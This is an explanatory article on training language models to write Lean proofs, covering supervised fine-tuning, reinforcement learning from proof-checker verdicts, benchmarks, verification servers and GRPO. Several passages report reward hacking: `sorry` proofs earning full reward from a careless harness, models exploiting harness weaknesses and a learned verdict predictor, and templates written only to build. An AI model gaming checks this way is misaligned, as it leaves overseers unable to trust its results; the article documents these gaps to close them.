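# Training language models to write formal proofs: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from a proof checker's verdicts

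## What a proof checker certifies and how a model learns from it

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs automatically. Most current research on training models to write such proofs uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the *Introduction* to Lean's reference manual. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older proof assistants. Because a proof assistant accepts or rejects proofs without human help, its verdicts can be used to train a language model. The model writes a proof, the proof assistant checks it, and training makes accepted proofs more likely in future. This is usually the second stage of training, after the model has learned to write the formal language by imitating existing proofs.

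### A theorem in Lean

The theorem below is a cut-down version of one in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement. It means that for any propositions p and q, given a proof hp of p and a proof hq of q, "q and p" holds. The proof comes after `by` and is a script of three tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. The initial goal is q ∧ p. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a conjunction follows from its two halves to replace this goal with two new ones, q and p. Then `exact hq` closes the first by supplying the hypothesis that matches it, and `exact hp` closes the second. The proof is complete when no goals remain. If the last two lines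 were swapped, Lean would report an error, because hp proves p where the goal is q.

Two parts of Lean process this text, the elaborator and the kernel. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the elaborator runs the tactics as it translates the text into a much simpler core language. The result is a proof term, `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hq, hp⟩`, which is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the proofs as a pair. In Lean's logic every proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so checking a proof means type checking. The kernel, the small core of the system, does this by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, this comparison determines whether the supposed proof is valid. The kernel doesn't check the tactics, so a different script that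 built the same term would get the same result.

Lean deliberately separates the tactics, which build proofs, from the kernel, which checks them. Tactics can be long, clever and full of bugs, but the kernel checks every term they produce, so the worst a buggy tactic can do is produce a confusing error message, according to Lean's *Tactic Proofs*. The kernel is also small enough that other programmers have rewritten it in Rust and in Lean itself, which allows cross-checking. Even so, Lean has had a soundness bug (a flaw through which false statements can pass as proved) and may well have others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses this worry. Still, a language model fits easily into this design as one more untrusted source of proofs, because nobody needs to know how the model found a script to rely on the result.

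### What acceptance means

When Lean accepts a theorem without errors or warnings, its kernel has checked a proof of the formal statement, given the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and its imports. This paraphrases the definition on the Lean manual's page about validating proofs.

Axioms are statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones, which mathematicians regard as harmless. If a file adds another, any theorem that depends on it is only as trustworthy as that axiom, and an axiom that contradicts the rest makes every theorem provable. The placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof, which Lean supplies with an added axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything, according to the Lean manual's list of axioms. The file still compiles, with a warning, but any theorem that relies on `sorry` remains unproved.

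The meaning of a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. In the Xena post's example, someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, since Lean accepts false statements as long as they are well formed, but no proof of it can compile. Mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a statement and for a statement together with its proof. That ambiguity is harmless in ordinary conversation, but it matters here because the kernel checks only that the proof matches the statement, not that the statement matches what a person meant. The mistake in the Fermat example makes the statement unprovable, so somebody would eventually notice. If a mistake instead made the statement easier than intended,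 a proof could compile and the kernel would be right to accept it, so there would be no failed proof to reveal the mistake.

A rejection carries less information than an acceptance. It means that this script is not a proof, or that the check exceeded its time limit, which was 300 seconds in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The theorem may still be true, and the attempt may be one line away from a correct proof.

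### How a model learns from examples and from verdicts

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Drawing one token after another from these probabilities produces a text, such as a proof y of a statement x. The probability that the model produces exactly y when given x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens.

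Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on given examples, here statements with verified proofs. It adjusts the network's parameters to raise log π(y | x) for each example, which makes the model more likely to write that proof and others like it. The model can learn this way only from proofs that a person or an earlier program has already found.

Reinforcement learning needs the statement but no worked answer. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number, the reward, and the update makes attempts with a high reward more likely. Researchers refer to the model in this role as the policy, meaning the thing that chooses outputs. With a proof checker the reward r(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts y as a proof of x and 0 otherwise, and the training aims to maximise

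J = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training theorems and y from π(· | x).

Since r takes only the values 0 and 1, J is simply the probability that a single attempt at a random training theorem succeeds.

The usual measure of success on a test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the checker. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that proves a theorem one time in a hundred will therefore prove it within 128 attempts about 72% of the time. In practice researchers run more than k attempts and average the results to reduce noise. A pass@k figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), one attempt was a search that could expand 512 goals and sample eight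 tactics for each, or 4,096 tactics in all. In the basic setting of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an attempt is one complete proof written from start to finish, so the two pass@1 figures are hardly comparable.

### The verdict compared with other graders

Most tasks have no checker. As Xin and colleagues note, the score in reinforcement learning for language models typically comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good an answer is. This network makes mistakes, and training a policy to raise its score tends to push it towards answers that the network overrates. Human graders are slower and far more expensive, they disagree with one another, and when tired they can miss a gap in a confidently written argument.

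Persuasive writing is much less likely to sway a proof checker, because the prose in a Lean file sits in comments, which never reach the kernel. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 writes its reasoning in such comments, between the tactics, because planning in ordinary language helps it find proofs, but the comments earn no reward if the proof is broken. The verdict is also repeatable, as long as the versions of Lean and its library stay fixed and the check finishes within the time limit. Each check takes little enough compute that a training run can do a great many of them.

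A proof checker needs a formal statement before it can check a proof, and writing one takes time. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, found that a trained person takes about 15 minutes on average to formalize a competition problem and about half that to review somebody else's version. The process therefore still involves human judgement, but this comes before training starts and concerns the statement rather than the proof. Very large proofs can also take a lot of memory to check. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, it produced 13 million lines of code. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile them that ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

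### The pipeline

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 follows the standard order of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues started with a model already trained on mathematical text and pretrained it further on code and mathematics, with an emphasis on formal languages. They then fine-tuned it on about 9.6 million sequences of Lean proof code, much of it written by earlier versions of the model and verified by Lean. For reinforcement learning, they selected about 4,500 theorems that the fine-tuned model proved on some attempts but not all, because a theorem the model never proves yields only zeros as rewards. The model sampled 32 candidate proofs for each theorem, and Lean checked each one and returned a 1 if it passed or a 0 if it failed. GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against the others at the same theorem, then updated the model to favor the proofs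 that had passed. The sampling, checking and updating then repeat.

### The benchmarks

Three collections of formal statements recur in the literature. miniF2F, by Zheng and colleagues, has 488 hand-formalized problems from school and university courses and from competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half are for validation and half for testing. ProofNet, by Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), has 371 undergraduate-level problems, mostly from popular textbooks, each with a formal statement, an informal statement and an informal proof. PutnamBench, by Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), had 640 theorems at its release, taken from the William Lowell Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, with 1,692 hand-made formalizations across Lean, Isabelle and Coq.

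None of these benchmarks has stayed hard. miniF2F was already saturated by October 2025, according to *Ax-Prover* (2025), a paper on a theorem-proving agent. When PutnamBench came out, Tsoukalas (2024) reported on the Lean community's forum that existing methods had solved one of its 640 Lean problems. By 25 August 2026 the benchmark had grown to 672 problems, and Aleph Prover, a system from the company Logical Intelligence, had proved all of them, according to the company's *Aleph prover* page. The organisers of a newer benchmark, lean-eval, collect problems meant to be hard for current systems. Axiom Prover ranks first on its Lean leaderboard, with 264 solved.

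### From GPT-f to the systems of 2026

Researchers applied this method to Metamath before Lean. Metamath is a proof system with one substitution rule and no high-level tactics. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) fine-tuned a model, GPT-f, on proof steps from Metamath's main library and had it search for proofs of the training theorems. They then added the proofs that the verifier accepted to the training data and trained again. They likened this loop to expert iteration, a technique from game-playing programs. The resulting system proved 56.22% of held-out theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. In 2022, Polu and colleagues applied the loop to Lean and called it expert iteration. Eight rounds on about 25,000 statements from Mathlib, Lean's main community library of formalized mathematics, raised pass@1 on held-out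 Mathlib theorems from 56.3% to 62.6%.

Lean suited language models much better than Metamath did. On the miniF2F test set, GPT-f reached a pass@1 of 1.3% in Metamath and 24.6% in Lean, with comparable training compute and the same test-time compute. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Lean's powerful tactics. In one of their examples, the model proved that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2 by calling a single tactic for nonlinear arithmetic with three hints, including that (a − b)² is never negative. That hint implies that 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. The tactic did the algebra but could not find the proof without help from the model.

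Expert iteration learns only from successes. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 added the reinforcement-learning stage described above, in which the model also learns from failed attempts, and in 2024 it solved 63.5% of the miniF2F test problems using tree search. Google DeepMind also used Lean to build AlphaProof, a reinforcement-learning system, as its vice president Pushmeet Kohli states on the Lean website. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 followed in 2025. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, reports that its AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the new Putnam exam in Lean in December 2025, eight of them within the time allowed to human contestants. The systems of 2026 use a lot of computation for each proof. Aleph Prover needed an average of about six hours and 74 dollars per PutnamBench problem, and built each proof from about 18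 lemmas. Scores like these measure a whole system, including its search, so they cannot by themselves show how much the training contributed.

### Two gaps

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace the steps from an informal problem to a reported score: somebody formalizes the problem, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and an evaluation program computes the score from the results. Only the kernel's check gives certainty. Errors can enter in the steps before and after it, and training makes them more serious because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, even when the reward is undeserved.

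One gap is that the training log can mark an attempt "accepted" when the kernel has not checked a complete proof. A grading harness sits between the model and the kernel. It assembles the Lean file, runs the check and converts the outcome into a reward. If the harness checks only for error messages, an empty proof containing `sorry` receives full reward, because `sorry` produces a warning rather than an error. Other weaknesses are subtler, and models have found some of them during training. This gap is an engineering problem, because the target is a definite formal statement and a sufficiently careful harness can establish whether the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement, and from which axioms.

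The other gap is between the formal statement and what its author intended. It is common even in material that researchers have used for years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F. No improvement to the kernel or the harness would have caught them, because the intention exists only in ordinary language and in people's heads, which a type checker cannot check. A person or another program has to read the formal statement and judge whether it expresses what the author intended.

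## The supervised stage: teaching the formal language first

Both of these gaps matter only once Lean accepts some of the model's proofs. Supervised fine-tuning comes first because a model that has seen little Lean writes almost no proofs that pass, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reinforce.

### The arithmetic of a first success

When all 32 of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's attempts at a theorem fail, the update has no basis for favoring any of them. As with pass@k, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³², where p is the success rate per attempt. The last column of the table below applies this formula to 4,500 theorems, about the number used in that training run.

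| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of a success among 32 attempts | Theorems out of 4,500 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | about 14 |
| 0.01 | 27.5% | about 1,240 |
| 0.3 | nearly 100% | practically all |

Solving this by sampling more takes a lot of compute, since at p = 0.0001 a single success takes 10,000 attempts on average. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations sometimes allow 1,024 attempts per theorem, but training runs rarely go beyond 8 to 32 because of the compute required.

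Success rates easily fall this low because every line of a proof has to be right. If a model gets each line past Lean with a probability of 70%, it will complete a 20-line proof about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per line the success rate is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. A line can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as a missing bracket or a lemma name that exists in one version of Mathlib but not in another. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, built an agent that translates research mathematics into Lean, and they had to warn it in its instructions that some search tools return names missing from the installed version.

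A poor starting model can also send training in the wrong direction. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) study this mathematically in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* For each possible step in a solution, they divide the probability of final success when the model chooses that step by the probability when it does not. Training on successful attempts makes the step more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the right way to open a proof is to split it into cases, but the model usually gets the syntax of the cases wrong, so only 1% of these attempts pass. If 5% of its other attempts pass, mostly by luck with a powerful automatic tactic, the ratio is 0.2 and training suppresses the right opening. If the model could write out the cases properly and half of those attempts passed, the ratio would be 10. Barzilai and colleagues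 prove that training can settle on an inferior solution when the starting model is poor. Their analysis uses an idealised model that only chooses among a fixed stock of skills, but the mechanism doesn't require unusual conditions.

### How DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 ran the stage

Xin and colleagues took their theorems from Mathlib, Lean Workbook (a large set of problems translated from ordinary language), the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet, and synthetic theorems made for the previous DeepSeek-Prover. To get enough proofs, they ran rounds of expert iteration, which brought the data to 9.6 million sequences.

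Between rounds, DeepSeek-Coder V2, a larger general-purpose coding model, added comments in ordinary language. It wrote a complete solution at the top of the proof and a short explanation before the individual tactics. Xin and colleagues had noticed that models set out detailed steps when they solve a problem in words, but in Lean they tend to use a series of high-level tactics and rely on brute force. This often works on easy goals, but on harder ones it hides the intermediate results the model needs to plan. The training data also included proofs without these comments, under a different prompt, so the finished model can write in either style.

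A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals in a side window after every tactic, but a model that writes a whole proof in one pass must keep track of them itself, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. So Xin and colleagues also ran the verified proofs through Lean, recorded the goals before and after each tactic, and inserted these proof states into the code as comments. In the theorem `both` from the previous section, the comment after `apply And.intro` would list the two goals q and p.

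Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, which for one example is

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t that count.

Tokens excluded from the training loss still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. In the examples with proof states, the loss covered only the inserted state and the rest of the proof after it. The model therefore learned to predict what Lean would report at that point and then continue the proof. This also prepared it for tree search, in which the program cuts a failed proof at the first error, adds the true state from Lean and has the model continue.

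Ji and colleagues made the opposite choice for a prover that calls Lean while it is still writing a proof. Their training examples contain Lean's error messages, but they excluded those tokens from the loss. The model doesn't have to learn to generate the messages because Lean supplies them when the model is in use.

The DeepSeek run covered 9 billion tokens, in batches of 2,048 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens each. Full sequences would make that about 1,100 updates. The learning rate stayed at 0.0001 after 100 warm-up steps.

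### Syntax before and after: Re:Form

Results for Lean provers usually give only the share of theorems proved, which doesn't distinguish a proof with a typing error from a proof with a bad idea. *Re:Form* (2025), by the Veri-Code Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates the two. It uses Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier that tries to prove that a program's code satisfies its specification. The specification consists of preconditions (what must hold before the program runs), postconditions (what the program guarantees afterwards) and conditions that hold throughout each loop. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, a postcondition might be that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. The model was given code without a specification and had to rewrite the program with one.

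Very little Dafny code is public, and the team found only about 1,200 usable programs online. The rest of their roughly 20,000 examples are machine-made, mostly translated from Python by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a trial, Claude had successfully translated 55 of 100 programs, the best result among eight models. When a translation failed, a script sent the verifier's error messages back to Claude for up to ten rounds of repair. The team used only 3,000 of the examples for the supervised stage (an appendix gives 5,000), and training took less than 40 minutes on eight GPUs at every model size. The table shows the results for one attempt at each of 512 held-out programs.

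| Model size (parameters) | Valid syntax before SFT | Valid syntax after | Verified before SFT | Verified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.5% | 80.1% | 1.6% | 33.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 5.5% | 84.2% | 1.2% | 41.6% |
| 3 billion | 6.6% | 88.7% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion | 17.6% | 90.8% | 3.7% | 53.3% |
| 14 billion | 5.9% | 94.3% | 2.5% | 62.9% |

Most of this improvement is in syntax. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of valid programs rose sixteenfold, while the share of those valid programs that also verified rose only from 42% to 67%. In the smallest model, that second share did not rise. The figures for the untrained models are rough, since 5.9% of 512 is only 30 programs. The verification rate can also overstate success, because the model writes the specification itself and a weak one is easy to satisfy. Between 18% and 34% of the fine-tuned models' outputs had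 a specification at least as strong as the reference.

The change is still decisive for reinforcement learning. The team sampled four attempts per program. If all programs were equally hard, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model would produce at least one verified attempt for about 10% of programs, and the fine-tuned model would do so for 98%.

### What else the examples teach

Besides syntax, a model learns from examples to produce the output format that the surrounding program expects. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prover receives a formal statement with a blank where the answer belongs, along with several candidate answers. It must write one proof and a list of the answers for which that proof should pass. The two starting models were already good at proving ordinary Lean theorems, but they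 had never written such a list, and only 0.04% and 0.37% of their outputs listed an answer that Lean accepted. After fine-tuning on 5,000 new examples, the figure was about 21% for both. The proofs in those examples came from the starting models' own attempts, filtered by Lean, and another language model added the lists, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught much new mathematics. It taught the models to use their existing ability in a format that could earn reward, and reinforcement learning then raised the figure to about 30%.

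This kind of short supervised stage exists mainly to get reinforcement learning going, and researchers call it a cold start. Ji and colleagues used about 7,000 examples to teach two existing provers to submit a draft to Lean in the middle of their reasoning, read the errors and revise. They considered the stage sufficient once the outputs followed the format. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a similar stage that taught an existing prover to call tools in a Lean environment.

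Library names are harder to isolate, because a wrong name and a misplaced bracket both appear as a failed check. The same goes for habits of proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a failed proof and an accepted proof of the theorem that sin 2x = 7/25 if sin(π/4 − x) = 3/5. Both begin with the same three tactics and end by calling a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic with some facts as hints. The hints in the failed proof are the upper bounds on sine and cosine, while those in the accepted proof are that √2 is not negative and that its square is 2. A mathematician wouldn't bother to state these last two facts on paper, but the tactic needs them, and a model can learn from examples to supply them.

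### Is "syntax first" the right description?

The idea that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches the formal language fits *Re:Form* well but DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 rather badly, because that model had already seen a good deal of Lean in pretraining. Before any supervised fine-tuning, it solved 29.7% of the miniF2F test with three sample proofs in its prompt and 128 attempts per problem, so it could write valid Lean. Fine-tuning raised this to 50.4%. In figures collected by Zhang and colleagues, the base model reached 42.2% with 6,400 attempts per problem, while the fine-tuned model reached 48.2% with 32. If fine-tuning had only made typing errors rarer, 200 times as many attempts should have closed most of the gap.

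Zhang and colleagues then took the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, which already knew the syntax, and fine-tuned it further on a collection that included about 220,000 statements with verified proofs and explanations in words. Its score with 32 attempts rose from 48.2% to 54.9%, and reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points more. The same fine-tuning added 0.6 points to Goedel-Prover, which had started from the same base model but had already trained on far more proofs. This suggests that the gain came from proofs the model had not yet learned from, and that the supervised stage provides much of the mathematical training when there are enough such proofs.

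A model can also get better at writing Lean that compiles without getting better at proving theorems. Jana and colleagues fine-tuned Leanstral 1.5, a 119-billion-parameter Lean model, to translate theorems and proofs into Lean. They tested it on 771 research-level theorems, with four attempts each and no tools. The share of theorems for which it produced a file that compiles rose from 18.4% to 29.3%, but the share with a faithful statement and a complete proof fell from 3.0% to 1.4%, or from about 23 theorems to 11. Their method adds a second training objective, which pulls together the model's internal representations of a theorem in words and in Lean, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have caused the drop.

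### Choices and their costs

The amount of data ranges from 3,000 examples in *Re:Form* to 9.6 million sequences at DeepSeek. The evidence above explains much of this range, since a few thousand examples can teach a syntax or format but not a broad repertoire of proofs. The Veri-Code Team kept *Re:Form*'s supervised stage small because they suspected that longer imitation would make the model memorise patterns and leave it less able to explore during reinforcement learning.

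Their results give some support for this. In one example, most of the 128 specifications they sampled from the fine-tuned model contained some of the provable postconditions, but none contained all of them. After reinforcement learning, the model combined them. The team guesses that the model had learned certain clauses in fixed combinations during supervised training. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of programs for which at least one of 128 attempts succeeded, which they take to mean that the small supervised stage had left enough variety. But they report no matching run with a much larger supervised stage, so the warning about too much fine-tuning is plausible but not demonstrated. Zhang and colleagues checked for the problem directly. Before starting reinforcement learning, they measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded at various sampling temperatures (settings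 that control randomness), and they judged both of their models varied enough.

Another choice is whether to train the model to write out its reasoning, which makes each attempt longer and so takes more compute. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had a limit of 2,048 tokens per proof in reinforcement learning, while Ji and colleagues allowed about 16,000 for reasoning and revision. The supervised DeepSeek model gained very little from writing comments, scoring 50.4% on miniF2F with them and 49.8% without, and 15.9% on ProofNet either way. *Re:Form* left out reasoning and comments altogether, but acknowledges that harder tasks may need them. Habits learned at this stage may also fade during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues had Claude write some of their examples in the style of someone checking a proof and finding the mistake, but their model's tendency to do this weakened during reinforcement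 learning.

Many teams get their examples from a stronger model (distillation). Ji and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair failed proofs and kept the repairs that passed Lean. Distillation is safer here than elsewhere because the checker removes the teacher's failed attempts before the student is trained on them. The student can also outperform the teacher. After supervised training alone, the Veri-Code Team's 14-billion-parameter model verified 8.3% of a harder set of Dafny programs, each built from several functions, compared with 2.7% for Claude.

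But distillation can leave less for reinforcement learning to add. Ji and colleagues applied plain reinforcement learning, without their mid-proof checks, to two 7-billion-parameter models. A distilled version of Kimina-Prover improved from 63.1% to 65.5% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B stayed at 75.6%, which they attributed to its extensive earlier distillation and reinforcement learning. It was still much better than the Kimina model, so this result gives little reason to avoid distillation.

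Finally, training a model on new examples can weaken skills it already has, as may have happened with Jana and colleagues' model. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by mixing their new examples with ordinary proving data.

### Can a strong model skip the stage?

Some researchers start reinforcement learning directly from a base model, an approach known as zero RL. If the supervised stage is meant to raise the success rate from near zero, a model whose rate is already well above zero shouldn't need it.

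Some current models already write the formal language well enough to start reinforcement learning without a separate supervised stage. In Jana and colleagues' test of research-level theorems, with four attempts and no tools, Claude Opus 5 produced a file that compiles for 89% of the theorems and GPT-5.6 Sol for 64%. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, managed 50%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, managed 5%. A file can compile with `sorry` in place of a proof, and Opus 5 produced a faithful statement with a complete proof for only 23% of the theorems, but that rate is ample for reinforcement learning. However, the developers of these models have already trained them beyond the raw base model, so in a sense the models have already been through the supervised stage.

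Lin and colleagues' experiment also offers some support for skipping the supervised stage. When they explained their unusual format to Leanstral 1.5 through instructions alone, Lean accepted an answer for 34.0% of the formal statements. Their own 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 8.1% before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 35.7% afterward. A large model that follows instructions well may therefore need no examples to learn a format, at least if it can already write Lean.

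The most direct comparison of the two stages comes from *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that reason in ordinary language and use formal tools to check their steps. The base model scored about 30%. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 42.7%, supervised fine-tuning alone to 49.8%, and the two in sequence to 51.9%. The paper calls the gain from reinforcement learning alone marginal, which seems understated for 12 of the eventual 22 points. Still, the results favor keeping the supervised stage, since it raised the score more on its own than reinforcement learning did. It is uncertain how far this carries over to writing complete Lean proofs.

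Demanding complete Lean proofs from a model that is bad at writing them can do harm. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model trained to follow each piece of reasoning in words with a full Lean proof. It earned the reward on 13.77% of one set of logic problems and 4.35% of another, and was less accurate after training than a model trained on final answers alone. By the arithmetic above, even a 4% success rate would usually give at least one success in a group of 32 attempts. But the proofs that passed were typically a single call to an automatic tactic and had little to do with the reasoning in words. A first success is of little use if it teaches the model the wrong thing, the danger that Barzilai and colleagues describe.

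Another way to start training a model that rarely succeeds is to reward an easier result. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave partial credit for programs that merely built. This made the first experiment trainable, but it also encouraged the model to write templates designed to build.

If a small supervised stage is enough, skipping it saves little computation. *Re:Form*'s supervised run used at most about five GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning for the 14-billion-parameter model took about 2,300 (64 GPUs for about 36 hours). Most of the cost of the supervised stage comes from making the examples. A fair test for Lean would train the same current base model with and without supervised examples, using the same total budget each time and including the cost of making the examples in that budget.

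## Turning accept or reject into a training update

Reinforcement learning can begin once the fine-tuned model can prove some of the training theorems some of the time. Each training step uses a few hundred verdicts to make one small change to the model.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of theorems, and the model samples a group of complete proofs for each one. A program extracts the Lean code from each output, adds the standard imports, and rejects any file that breaks simple rules, for example by containing `sorry`. A pool of Lean processes checks the rest. Accepted proofs receive a reward of 1 and all others 0, including those that never reached Lean. The program compares the rewards within each group to calculate how strongly to encourage or discourage each proof, then updates the model's parameters accordingly. The next step uses new theorems and the updated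 model.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports how long these stages took for a prover with 8 billion parameters. Each training step covered 128 theorems with eight proof attempts each, 1,024 in total, and took about 1,050 seconds on eight GPUs. Writing the proofs and updating the model took about 630 seconds. Checking the proofs in Lean took the other 420 seconds, even with 64 processes running at once, and the GPUs had to wait for it to finish.

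### Verification servers

Before Lean can check a short proof, it has to load Mathlib, which can take as long as the check. A verification server avoids reloading it for every proof. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes the server used for the Kimina-Prover models. It keeps a pool of Lean processes open and splits each file into a header, which contains only the imports, and a body, which contains the theorem and proof. If an idle process has already loaded the same header, the server sends it only the body.

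On a test set of 9,419 valid proofs, with 64 processor cores, this reuse cut the average time per proof from 0.099 to 0.051 seconds. The whole set took just under 8 minutes, compared with about 13 for the next-fastest tool. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a newer cloud service for Lean, reports that the Kimina server matches the new service's throughput.

Adding processors speeds up proof checking, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 32 cores made the Kimina server nearly four times as fast, but going from 32 to 64 made it only about 1.5 times as fast. In a test of their own system, Milikic and colleagues gained 15% by going from 32 to 64 processes and less than 1% by going from 64 to 96, probably because a batch can't finish before its slowest proof does.

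### Why a correct proof can score 0

Some tactics can run for a very long time, so every training run needs a time limit for checking proofs. Milikic and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per proof and counted a timeout as a failure in the reward. In a sample of 24,576 attempts, 870 timed out. When they rechecked these with a 600-second limit, 797 finished and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid, compared with 63.9% of the attempts that had finished within 60 seconds. A timeout was therefore only weak evidence that a proof was invalid.

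A shorter limit saves time but rejects more correct proofs. With a limit of 13 seconds, a training step took 720 seconds instead of 1,050, but the model learned less. The team also tried a hybrid, in which two neural networks on the GPUs predicted Lean's verdicts while Lean ran. After about 90 seconds, the program kept the verdicts Lean had returned (43%) and used predictions for the rest. The table shows the results on all 488 miniF2F problems after one pass through the training theorems.

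| Source of the reward | Time per step | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 s | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 s | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean and predictions | 720 s | 62.2% | 72.4% |

Lean checked the final proofs in every case, so the predictor's mistakes did not inflate the hybrid's scores. But the model can learn to exploit those mistakes, as it can with any learned grader. The share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. In a run with a smaller predictor that used less compute, the share reached 99.6%.

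The version of Lean can also affect the verdict. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs under both version 4.15.0 and a release candidate of 4.9.0. The verdicts differed for 259 proofs, 247 of which the older version accepted and the newer one rejected. Researchers therefore fix the versions for a whole project. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026), which uses the Kimina server to guide a proof search, specifies Lean 4.15.0 and an exact revision of Mathlib.

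The grading harness can also reject correct proofs. Milikic and colleagues' benchmark harness compares the theorem in the finished file with the expected one, to stop a model from proving something easier. It compares their printed forms, so it may reject a valid proof just because the model renamed a variable, writing "for all m" instead of "for all n". A proof that runs past the model's output limit also scores 0, even if every line up to that point is right.

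### From rewards to an update

GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. It first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the others at the same theorem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G),

where rᵢ is the reward of proof i, G is the number of proofs in the group, and std is the standard deviation. The update then adjusts the model to increase

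J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min(wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D(π ‖ π_ref) } ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the average over theorems x from the training set and over groups of proofs y₁ … y_G of each theorem.
- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in proof i, and t runs through those tokens.
- π is the current model, π_old is the version that wrote the proofs, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning.
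- wᵢₜ is the probability that π gives to token t of proof i, given the theorem and the earlier tokens, divided by the probability that π_old gave it.
- clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is w itself if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits.
- D(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is 0 when they are identical, and β sets how heavily it counts.

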